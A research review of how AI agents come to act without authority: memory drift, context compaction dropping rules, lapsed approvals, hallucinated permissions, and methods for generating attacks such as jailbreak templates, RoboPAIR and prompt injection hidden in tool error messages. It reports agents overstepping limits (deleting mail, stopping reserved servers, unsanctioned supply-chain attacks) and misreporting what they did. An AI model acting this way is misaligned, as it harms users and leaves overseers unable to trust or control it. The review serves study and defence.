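A false note in an agent's memory can affect every later task, while a false state description may last for only one. The evidence on this comes from software agents. OpenClaw is a personal agent that keeps its memory, standing instructions and user profile in files that it reads again in later sessions. If a user in a hurry tells it to send one email without asking first, it might save "the user prefers no confirmation", which turns a single exception into a standing permission.

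Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested whether ordinary use causes this kind of drift. They used GPT-5.4 to write 70 everyday, attack-free conversations of 24 turns each, then made four more versions of each by adding a single injected message. They ran the conversations on OpenClaw with four models and scored the changes to OpenClaw's files for weaker confirmation rules, wider tool use and more unsupervised action, with higher scores being worse.

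Routine conversations scored between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model. The injected versions scored slightly lower on average for Kimi K2.5 (4.4, against 4.5 for routine conversations) and MiniMax M2.7 (6.4 against 6.7), slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (5.54 against 5.47), and clearly higher only for Grok 4.20 (4.5 against 3.9). So most of the drift occurred without an attacker. However, the score covers only what the agent wrote in its files, not whether it later did anything unauthorised. Xu and colleagues could bring the score close to zero by having another model review and undo risky changes, but this produced many false alarms.

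Agents also merge and rewrite entries in their memories, which can remove the limits on a permission. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of long-running agents, describes "authority collapse", in which the rewritten memory keeps a claim but drops its source's restrictions on how the agent may use it. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The review also reports that when facts reversed over time, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory. The ground robot of Nagaraja and colleagues, which reads stored notes from earlier steps, could have the same problems, but these results don't cover robots.

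### Misleading evidence

An agent may also find false material while it works. Golinelli and colleagues planted traps in web-security exercises, where an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. The traps included fake results and links to decoy pages, while the real solution stayed the same. Agents that still found the string typically took about 20 more turns. The effect on success ranged from none to a model failing every exercise it had solved without traps. One of the two most damaging kinds of trap tried to replace the agent's goal, which is close to prompt injection, so false evidence alone did not cause all of this damage.

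*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of false evidence more cleanly. Its test software, Potemkin, sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. In one experiment, agents judged whether claims were true after retrieving ten passages. They gave a wrong verdict 8% of the time without interference, 40% with one false passage among the ten, and 56% with three. Five false passages added little more. These rates exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

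Agents reached wrong verdicts 55% of the time when passages were written in the plain, neutral style of a news agency, compared with 42% for formal passages full of citations and 37% for rumours. A false note such as "room 12 vacated at 13:40" has the same neutral style.

A second experiment tried to trap agents in loops of fake academic papers that cited one another. GPT-4o entered the loops in 95% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Llama 3 70B entered in 6%, but it rarely followed references, so Zhan and colleagues treat it as untested. All five models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily misled. Neither Potemkin nor AgentLSD measured permissions directly. They show how easily false evidence changes an agent's conclusions, and if what an agent thinks it may do depends on one of those conclusions, that would change too.

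### Approvals that outlast their conditions

An agent can also act on an outdated approval when everything it read was accurate at the time. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all covering flaws that have since been fixed. In five cases, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed. For example, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and OpenClaw ran the new version under the old approval.

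In the other 12 nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. A user might approve a command on one machine and the product would run it on another, or the approval screen would leave out some of the command's arguments. Up-to-date context wouldn't have prevented these 12 failures. The 17 cases show that such failures occur in real products, but not how often, because Santos-Grueiro selected them from published advisories.

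He then tested whether agents notice when an approval lapses. Five models carried out 18 software tasks under an instruction to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the system withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often it completed the change without authority:

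| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's counts are smaller because its provider refused some requests. With no signal, some failures were unavoidable because the agent could not know that the approval was gone. The last column is more worrying because only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool after the change. The three stronger models almost always respected a withdrawal when notified of it, but two of them often didn't check for one.

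Ordinary success scores don't reveal when an agent acts on outdated approval. In three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent changed a customer's record. The benchmark's scorer gave full credit for every unauthorised change.

His remedy, commit-time authorisation, checks for a complete and current justification at the moment a change takes effect. The approval must still be in force and cover this exact action, the facts it relied on must still hold, and any earlier steps it required must be finished. A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a document. The document moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the second approval. A system that checks the conditions separately finds an approval in force (the first)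 and a correct version number (from the second), so it allows a change that no current approval covers.

Software can check the approval and write a database change as one indivisible step, because the change takes effect in an instant. But a robot's drive takes minutes, and the operator may withdraw permission partway through. The robot would have to repeat the check during the drive and have a safe way to stop.

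### Summaries of long histories

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the agent software has a model summarise the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Because the summary is meant to keep the task going, it can easily leave out a restriction that hasn't mattered yet.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives a reason why the goal usually survives and the rules may not. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. In that study, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced a larger test, ConPACT, on which compaction kept an average of 17% of users' constraints, according to the review of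 long-running agents. The difference between these results suggests that the loss depends heavily on the kind of rule and on how the software summarises. On ConPACT, extracting the constraints separately and attaching them to the summary preserved most of them.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the deletion of rules during compaction from an effect researchers had already measured, in which rules become harder for the model to notice in a long text. It also describes an attack in which planted text makes the summariser more likely to drop a legitimate rule.

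Something like this seems to have happened to Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user whose account Willison quotes on his blog. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which made the agent lose the instruction and start clearing out old mail. Compaction can't be the whole explanation, because the agent kept going despite several new messages telling it to stop.

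### An approval that disappears

The following hypothetical case applies this to the hospital robot:

1. At 13:00 the operator tells the robot that it may use the staff lift to take package P1 to Station 101. Using the lift is now in Π_M(s, t).
2. At 13:20 the operator withdraws the permission because staff need the lift for patients. Using the lift is no longer in the set.
3. At 13:40, after many camera descriptions and route updates, the software compacts the history. The summary records the destination, the deadline, that the robot has collected P1, and that the operator approved the staff lift. It omits the withdrawal.
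4. At 13:50 the model compares two routes, finds that the lift is faster and approved, and outputs a tool call to use it.
5. The robot enters the lift without authority.

Every statement in the summary is true, and the operator did approve the lift at 13:00. The context is misleading only because of what the summary omits. No attacker is involved, and the model doesn't invent a permission. Software experiments support each step in this sequence, but neither Dorzhiev nor Liu and colleagues tested a robot whose history had been compacted.

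A permission check may fail in the same way if it reads the summary. Some systems have a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions, which other software then enforces. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, Progent, in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in all of them the software inserted the summary as a user message. Progent looks for the user's request in that position, so it treats the summariser's words as the user's.

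In one banking test, the user had named the account for a rent payment, and a planted notice gave a different account as plain data. Progent's rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When the same models wrote the rules from the user's own words, the rules never allowed it. Summaries could also widen permissions even without planted text. In another banking test, Fei and colleagues removed the planted text from 16 summaries. The resulting rules still permitted something new in 9 cases, though none named the attacker's account.

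A better summariser can't fully solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Take any system that sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it permits an action based on a record from a legitimate source, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote the record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records exactly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept forged records as often as genuine ones. An injected order is easier to spot because genuine records don't usually address the model. In the tests, summarisers often flagged injected orders but rarely flagged false data.

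Their solution still lets the agent read the summary but gives the permission check only the user's original messages, which the software numbers and cryptographically signs as they arrive. If any message is missing, the check permits nothing. In the lift example, the operator's 13:20 message would either reach the check or leave a gap in the numbering that blocks the action. This works only if the withdrawal arrives as a message to the robot. If the operator had instead cancelled the permission in the hospital's scheduling system, the list of messages would be complete but out of date, and the robot would have to query that system before entering the lift.

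## When does a model act on a permission nobody gave?

In the lift example, the operator had at least approved the lift once. A hallucinated permission never existed. Suppose the hospital robot finds a queue at Station 101, nobody has mentioned Station 103, and the log shows a tool call to drive there. Four behaviours can leave much the same log:

- The model falsely believes it has permission. It plans as if staff had approved Station 103 as an alternative.
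- The model stretches an ambiguous request. The order was to take the package "to the nurses", and the model reads that as covering any nurse station.
- The model knows it lacks permission and proceeds. It has read the rule "deliver only to Station 101" and drives to 103 anyway.
- The model claims afterwards that someone gave permission. Its report to the operator mentions a nurse's approval that never happened.

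"Believes" and "knows" are shorthand for how a model behaves across cases. If a model believes an action is allowed, it should say so when asked and stop once someone corrects it.

A false claim of approval concerns the report, not the drive, so it can follow any of the other three behaviours. If the model believed the nurse had agreed, its report repeats an honest mistake. If it had read the rule, the report hides a violation. The tool call looks the same either way, so a tester needs other evidence:

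| Behaviour | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| False belief | The model says beforehand that the action is allowed, and stops when corrected |
| Stretched request | The model stops when the operator words the request precisely, and people disagree about the original wording |
| Knowing violation | The rule was in the context, the model's reasoning restates it, and the action follows anyway |
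| False claim afterwards | The report mentions an approval, but the time-stamped log has none before the action |

No single piece of evidence can establish whether a model falsely believed it had permission, partly because its stated reasons may not match what drives its output. The most useful test is probably to correct the model and see whether it stops. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals partway through a task, the three stronger models often acted on the lapsed approval if they got no signal of the change, but almost never did after a notice, which suggests they had believed the approval was still valid.

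### Invented facts and invented replies

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, an early attempt to measure this kind of error, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a hallucinated action as one that conflicts with the agent's instructions, its history or what it currently observes. One kind is acting on user intentions that go beyond the stated task. They ran software agents in six existing test environments, froze the context just before a decision where agents tended to go wrong, and asked a range of models for the next action. Another model then judged whether the action was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

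The models that completed the whole test hallucinated the next action in 29% to 44% of cases. Most of these errors, such as clicking a button that wasn't there, had nothing to do with permission. The more relevant cases are those in which a colleague asks the agent something it has no information about. Models made up an answer or ignored the question in 32% to 50% of them. In one case, an agent asked a colleague to approve deleting code repositories. She asked a follow-up question, and the agent answered "1-2 weeks" with no basis. If she then approved the deletion, her approval would be based partly on an invented fact.

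Zhang, Sun and colleagues also saw agents invent a reply when a person hadn't answered, then act as if it were real. If the agent was waiting for approval, the invented reply is a clear case of hallucinated permission. They don't report how often this happened. The judge's scores matched human labels only about 76% of the time, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

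### HALLPERM: undocumented parameters and claimed privileges

Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) set out to measure hallucinated permissions directly in *HALLPERM*. A model learns what a tool can do from its schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. Alam and colleagues wrote two schemas for each tool. The model sees the documented schema, S^d. The actual schema, S^a, adds hidden parameters that the server would silently accept, some of which are risky. For example, the model sees a code-running tool with one parameter, the code, but the server would also accept a setting that turns off the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach.

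They then computed two rates over the set E of test cases:

- The Implicit Privilege Escalation Rate is (1/|E|) Σ 1[the call contains a risky hidden parameter].
- The Semantic Risk Rate is (1/|E|) Σ 1[the model's text claims a privilege that a risky hidden parameter would give].

To find such claims, the software first searches the response for phrases such as "outside the sandbox" or "admin access". A language model then judges the responses that match.

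The six tools handled files, databases, running code, messages, user records and, as a harmless control, the weather. User requests came in four styles: a direct order, a description of a problem, a very short command and an urgent plea. Each request ran under two system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. The baseline prompt told the model that if a task needed something the schema didn't show, it should "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway". The hardened prompt told it to use only documented parameters and to inform the user if they weren't enough. Testing 16 models, from a small Llama to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 16 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 768 cases.

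Models submitted a risky hidden parameter in 0.78% of cases and claimed privileged behaviour in 65.95%. They submitted these parameters less often under the hardened prompt than under the baseline (0.60% against 0.93%), but claimed privileged behaviour slightly more often (67.3% against 64.6%). Alam and colleagues call the gap between the submission and claim rates a "safety illusion", in which a check on parameters passes a call whose accompanying text expresses unsafe intent.

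### What the HALLPERM numbers can support

The 0.78% is six events out of 768. Three came from Qwen2.5-7B, two from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen2.5-14B, all small open-weights models. The eight proprietary models produced none.

The rates for the two system prompts don't match the described design. Each prompt should have had 384 cases, but 0.93% of 384 is 3.6 events and 0.60% is 2.3. The rates do fit 4 events in 432 cases and 2 in 336, which add up to the right totals, and the claim rates fit the same split (279 of 432 and 226 of 336). The two prompts probably had unequal numbers of cases, so the comparison between them isn't properly matched. The reported 35% reduction in hidden parameters would then be a difference between four events and two, which could easily be chance.

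Two smaller errors don't change the overall result. The results by model are labelled "baseline", but the numbers are consistent only if each model had 48 cases, which means they cover both prompts. The 65.95% figure is the average of the two prompts' rates, while the pooled rate is 505 of 768, or 65.8%.

The low rate also understates how often models invent parameters, because a call counts only if the model guesses a parameter on the hidden list. If the model makes up a plausible name that the server doesn't recognise, the published breakdown puts the call in the same group as calls that used only documented parameters.

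A bigger problem is that "permission" in this test refers to the tool's schema, not the user's consent. In one published case, the user asks the model to run code outside the sandbox, and the baseline prompt includes an instruction to try. The model sends an ordinary call and writes that the code will run outside the sandbox, which is false because the server would run it inside. In another case, the user asks for a secret copy of a conversation, and the model writes that it will send the message discreetly. Both are false claims about what the tool can do, and neither shows a model inventing a principal's consent. Perhaps only the two hidden parameters under the hardened prompt broke an explicit instruction.

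The claim rate for the code tool is 100% across all models, request styles and both prompts. That is surprisingly high, since the hardened prompt told models to explain when they couldn't do the task. A refusal such as "I can't run this outside the sandbox" contains one of the search phrases, and the judge may have counted some refusals as claims. The detector agreed well with human labels on 100 cases (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the published results aren't enough to tell whether refusals inflated the rate.

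Alam and colleagues ran each case once and executed no tool calls, but their study is still a useful warning that a valid tool call can come with a false account of what it does. An operator who reads that account may think the agent has done something it hasn't.

### Stretched requests

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about consent. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, tests whether software agents stay within what the user delegated, even when overstepping does no harm. In one example, similar to the incident with Summer Yue's inbox, an agent that should only suggest emails to archive or delete also archives and deletes some, though nothing important is lost.

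Each task has an authorisation contract A = (I, C, O), where I is the user's instruction, C is the set of criteria for completing the task, and O is the set of actions that would exceed the instruction. A run is out of authorisation if the agent performs any action in O, whether or not it meets C. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, so the run counts as both complete and out of authorisation.

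Zhang, Li and colleagues turned 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped their authority into working simulations, then varied them to make 286 tasks. Nothing in the simulation blocks the forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who speaks only when contacted. The user agrees to proposals within the contract, refuses those outside it, and answers questions without volunteering its limits.

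Four models, each run at low and high reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, overstepped their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across the combinations of model, effort and software, the rate ranged from 10.5% for one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Overall, the rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action, about the same as the rate for all runs.

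Zhang, Li and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressure to overstep, so the tasks aren't a sample of ordinary requests. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. Even for these tasks, the measured rate may be too low, because an agent could overstep in a way that the contract doesn't list.

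In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of the time under a malicious injection. The ordinary pressures could come from the user's instructions or from files, memory and messages. In the hospital, the queue at Station 101 would be one such pressure. An agent that resists injected instructions can therefore still exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it.

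Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for model, software, effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents may ask more often when the limit is easier to notice. But it fits the idea that some overstepping comes from ambiguity that a question can clear up.

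In many of these runs, the agent seems to have read the request too broadly. For example, a request to consult a forum doesn't explicitly forbid posting, and someone might take it to include asking a question there. Other runs are harder to excuse, such as one in which the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a target figure in its workspace, and the agent searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The benchmark records only whether the forbidden action happened, so it can't be used to count how often the agent wrongly believed the action was allowed and how often it knowingly broke the rules.

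### Acting after reading the rule

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) presents CAPE-Bench, a test designed to isolate violations that an agent commits knowingly. It has 24 kinds of simulated IT task, such as exporting data or granting access. Each task comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. That fact permits a critical action in only one of the versions. A violation counts as informed only if the agent had read the deciding fact before acting.

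In one run, the agent had to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month. It looked up an expensive group of servers and found that another team had reserved them and that stopping them was not allowed. In its reasoning, the agent noted the restriction and the need for permission. It stopped the servers anyway, then asked for permission as if it hadn't stopped them yet. After the request was denied, it described the shutdown in its report as something it hadn't done.

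This looks like a knowing violation followed by a false report, but the model may have expected the system to refuse the command. Right after issuing it, the model began its reasoning with "It stopped!" and remarked that the command had worked although stopping was not allowed. If it did expect a refusal, it was treating what the software let it do as a guide to what it was permitted to do.

The four open-weights models differed widely:

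| Model | Violations after reading the fact | False reports after such violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

Gemma-4 and gpt-oss broke the rule more often than Muse and Qwen3.8 but misreported it far less often. With only four models, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it shows that a model that rarely breaks the rule doesn't necessarily report its violations honestly.

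Fayyazi and colleagues trained a probe, like the one Ye and colleagues used for role tags, to predict violations from the model's internal activations just before it wrote each tool call. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen other action. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A classifier that read only the text reached 0.93, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning reached 0.94. When the comparison was with the same action in the permitted version, both text methods did slightly better than the probe (0.95 against 0.92). So at that moment, examining the internal states gave no advantage over reading the text. Just after the agent read the deciding fact, the probe beat the text methods, but its score of 0.58 was barely better than guessing.

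The title's claim that the agent "knew" therefore needs care. Fayyazi and colleagues interpret the probe as detecting the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. A result from another benchmark, in which attackers signed planted orders with the user's name, supports them. The probe did not flag agents that obeyed, as expected if the agents took the orders to be genuine. But it may have missed these cases because the tasks were unfamiliar, and it did work there after the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks. A second probe, meant to recover the deciding fact from the model's activations at the moment of the violation, scored 0.94 for Muse and 0.03 for gpt-oss. Having the rule in the context may therefore affect models quite differently, and the evidence for calling gpt-oss's violations "knowing" is weak.

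Fayyazi and colleagues also restarted runs from just before a violation and used the first probe to check every proposed action. The first time the probe flagged an action, the software shifted the model's activations away from violating and had it rewrite the step. For later flags, the software asked a simulated approver before the action ran. The share of runs with a violation fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma-4, from 41% to 7% for Qwen3.8, from 35% to 20% for Muse and from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. The agents still completed almost all of the authorised work they had done before. Correcting only a single step was much less effective. On Gemma-4, 70% of the violations it prevented recurred within six turns, presumably because whatever led the model to the action was still in its context.

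### False reports and invented justifications

Agents that asked for permission after acting were more likely to give a false final report. Across 1,081 informed violations by three of the models, the report was false in 70% of runs where the agent asked afterwards and 8% of the others. However, much of this gap comes from differences between models. Muse asked afterwards in 43% of its violations, and about 70% of its reports were false whether it asked or not. When Fayyazi and colleagues compared runs within the same model and kind of task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request, down from almost 9 times in the raw figures.

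Forgetting doesn't explain most of these false reports. Showing the model the true record of actions just before it wrote its report lowered the rate of false reports after a late request only from 80% to 71%.

Typically, the agent falsely reports that it couldn't act because permission was denied, which conceals the action but doesn't invent an approval. The scoring also counts reports in which the agent claims it was authorised when approval came only after it acted. The published rates don't separate these two kinds of report, so they can't show how often an agent claims a permission it never had.

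The paper's best evidence of invented permission comes from customer-service agents running on four older proprietary models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes these agents made to customers' records. For 26% of the 227 changes that broke policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look allowed, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agents never did this before any of the 667 permitted changes.

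The zero is not very surprising, since an agent making a permitted change needs no false excuse. The 26% matters more, because those agents themselves supplied the missing condition for a permission. It is unclear whether they believed the condition was met. Fayyazi and colleagues write that the agents "fabricate" the authorisation, but a model that misread the booking date would produce the same sentence. The researchers had no access to the models' internal states and didn't test whether a correction would have stopped the change.

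### GPT-6 Astra and "use your best judgement"

The main evidence on newer proprietary models comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that the real target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

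Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In runs where it thought a person had replied, it could have falsely believed it had permission or read too much into a vague sentence. But in some runs, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Those runs are closer to a knowing violation, because the model had a reason to doubt the approval and proceeded anyway. The two earlier models never asked for permission, but Astra's runs show that asking doesn't guarantee restraint.

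AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited the test to named components inside the local environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, and ambiguous instructions are a much weaker explanation for these attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model's justification was that the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it. The second justification assumes that anything the instructions don't forbid is allowed, which is the reverse of how the hospital mission works.

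Astra may also have noticed that the environment was a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation. If the model thought the targets were fake, it may have treated the attack as part of the exercise. In that case, the rates wouldn't apply directly to real systems, although AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

An incident in July shows that even testers can find it hard to define what an agent is authorised to do. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. AISI had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network, but had given them internet access to download tools. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access. In the most serious case, AISI is unsure how far the model, Anthropic's Mythos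 5, recognised that it was dealing with real people. The model could plausibly have stretched the request it was given, or falsely believed that the people were part of the simulation.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest the opposite. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra states that the model stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may overstep less often across ordinary coding work but more often on a difficult hacking task where an out-of-scope route leads to the goal. An average over routine tasks is weak evidence of how the model behaves on that kind of hacking task.

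OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned release. Fayyazi and colleagues quote the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also cited how it communicated back to the user. The statement covers both unauthorised action and poor reporting but gives no rates or examples, so readers can't tell from it which of the four behaviours OpenAI saw.

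### Robots

None of these studies tested whether a robot invents permissions, and *MIRAGE-Bench* leaves embodied agents to future work. A robot's planner may run on the same kind of model as the software agents, so it would probably invent permissions sometimes too, but the software results give no basis for estimating how often.

The paired design of CAPE-Bench would suit the hospital robot. In one version, the mission allows delivery to Station 103 if there is a queue at 101, while the other names only Station 101. Everything else stays the same, including the queue. If the robot drives to 103 equally often in both versions, the mission's limit isn't affecting its choice. The tester could also ask the planner beforehand whether the robot may go to 103, and see whether a correction changes the route.

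A VLA would be harder to test because it may output motor commands with no reasoning or final report, leaving only its movements and internal activations as evidence. The tester could see it reach for the wrong package, but would struggle to tell whether it falsely believed it had permission or failed to recognise the package.

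## How are the attacks generated?

To test whether the hospital robot keeps to its mission, a tester has to supply something that could make it stray, such as a sign, a false record, a misleading tool message or a mission that is hard to finish within its limits. The tester can write this material once and use it on every system, or have software revise it in response to each system's behavior. Revision takes more work but usually finds more failures.

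### Fixed templates

A fixed template is a piece of text with a gap for the action the attacker wants. The tester fills the gap with each action on a list, runs each version a set number of times and stops at the end of the list. The tester changes nothing in response to a failure. The 20 printed notes in the fruit-sorting study were also a fixed set.

Fixed attacks take little effort and are easy to repeat, and they can be effective. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes requests for seven harmful actions on each of three systems: Nvidia's Dolphins driving model; a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that ran GPT-3.5. Direct requests usually failed. A hand-written template that told the model to add a second, unrestrained answer worked in 94 of 105 trials.

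A fixed set of attacks leaves out any that its writer didn't think of. It also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train a model on the published phrases or write a filter for them. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the developers prepared for that test.

### Mutating a seed attack

Mutation starts from one attack and makes small changes to it. Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, applied this to error messages from tools. When a tool fails, an agent has to read the error and try to fix the problem. Patel and Pai suspected that models would therefore follow an instruction in an error message more readily than the same instruction in a normal result. Their attacker controls one tool of a coding assistant, a code search, and wants the assistant to email workspace data to an outside address. The search works as follows:

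1. Start from one seed error message that contains the instruction.
2. Make variants that each change one property: the type of error, the tone of the instruction, the amount of official-looking detail, the instruction's position in the message, its technical specificity or its urgency. A seventh kind of change only rewords the message.
3. Run the variants, keep the three that worked best and mutate those.
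4. Stop when the improvement falls below five percentage points.

After one round, at least one variant worked on each of the four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The only change that worked on all four was putting the instruction in the middle of the message, between the explanation of the error and a harmless continuation.

Patel and Pai conclude that error messages triple the success rate of ordinary injection, from 16.7% to 50%. These percentages come from very few cases. An instruction in a normal result worked in 2 of 12 cases (three messages on each of four models), and the seed error message worked on two of the four models. The 100% they report after mutation is for the best variant on each model. Across all 158 variants, the rate was 46%, ranging from 23% on GPT-5.5 to 67% on GLM-5.1. Error messages are probably a weak point, but the size of the effect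 is uncertain.

This kind of search is unlikely to find an attack that has little in common with its seed, and it can miss one that needs two changes at once if neither helps alone. A robot's navigation software also returns errors, for instance when a path is blocked, so the same method could test whether the hospital robot accepts a new destination from an error message.

Patel and Pai also tried their messages on two finished products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which ran two of the same models. None worked, and both products flagged the instructions as attempts to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the products' instruction files and approval prompts, and the agent's ability to search with another tool instead. But they reused their existing messages and didn't evolve new ones against the products.

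### Synthesising whole environments

In these methods, the tester still decides where the planted text goes. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates that decision and also builds the surrounding environment, starting from ordinary tasks in existing datasets.

1. A language model infers what kind of system the tasks would run on and writes it as a working program, with data, rules and tools. One agent tries out the tools while another checks the results, and the software discards programs that score too low.
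2. A model fills the program with starting data and writes long tasks for a user to request.
3. The software looks for places to attack. A suitable place is a free-text field, such as a comment, that one tool can write to and another can read. It then watches an agent do the ordinary task and keeps only the fields the agent reads, preferring those it reads early.
4. An attacking model chooses a field, writes an instruction suited to that environment, wraps it in one of six standard framings and adds it to the field.

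The process ends when every task has an attack in each framing. It doesn't revise failed attacks. Of 51 environments set aside for testing, 28 had a field that an attack could use. The final test has 87 tasks that take about 16 steps each.

The framing often mattered more than the model. Depending on the framing, GPT-4.1 carried out the planted instruction 1% to 76% of the time, GPT-5 1% to 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4% to 63%. The framing that worked best on GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 succeeded only 33% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was most vulnerable to a different one. Testing with a single framing could therefore have ranked these models in almost any order.

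The environments can only cover the kinds of work found in the original datasets, and Mou and colleagues leave out agents that use a web browser. The search also rejects fields such as IDs and timestamps because they can't hold an instruction. This gap is more serious for the hospital robot, because those are the fields an attacker would falsify to contaminate the context, for example the time in a room record.

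### An attacker model that revises its attempts

RoboPAIR, the main method in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, gives a language model the job of attacker and lets it learn from each reply. The input is a harmful action and a description of the robot's commands. In each round:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target, which is the robot's own language model, replies.
3. A judge model scores the reply from 1 to 10 for how well it meets the harmful request. A fourth model, the syntax checker, scores whether the robot's software could run the commands in the reply.
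4. The prompt, the reply and both scores go back to the attacker model.

The loop stops when both scores reach 10, or after ten rounds, when the researchers use the best attempt so far. They compared it with four other methods. One was PAIR, an earlier loop for chatbots that has no syntax checker. Another, the "in-context" method, waits for the robot to refuse and then asks for the same movements without the incriminating details. The table shows the number of successes out of 35:

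| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| In-context | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

RoboPAIR did far better than PAIR, partly because PAIR's prompts often led to commands the robot couldn't run. But the two fixed methods did almost as well as RoboPAIR, so the loop added little on these systems. A loop should help more against a model that has learned to resist the known templates.

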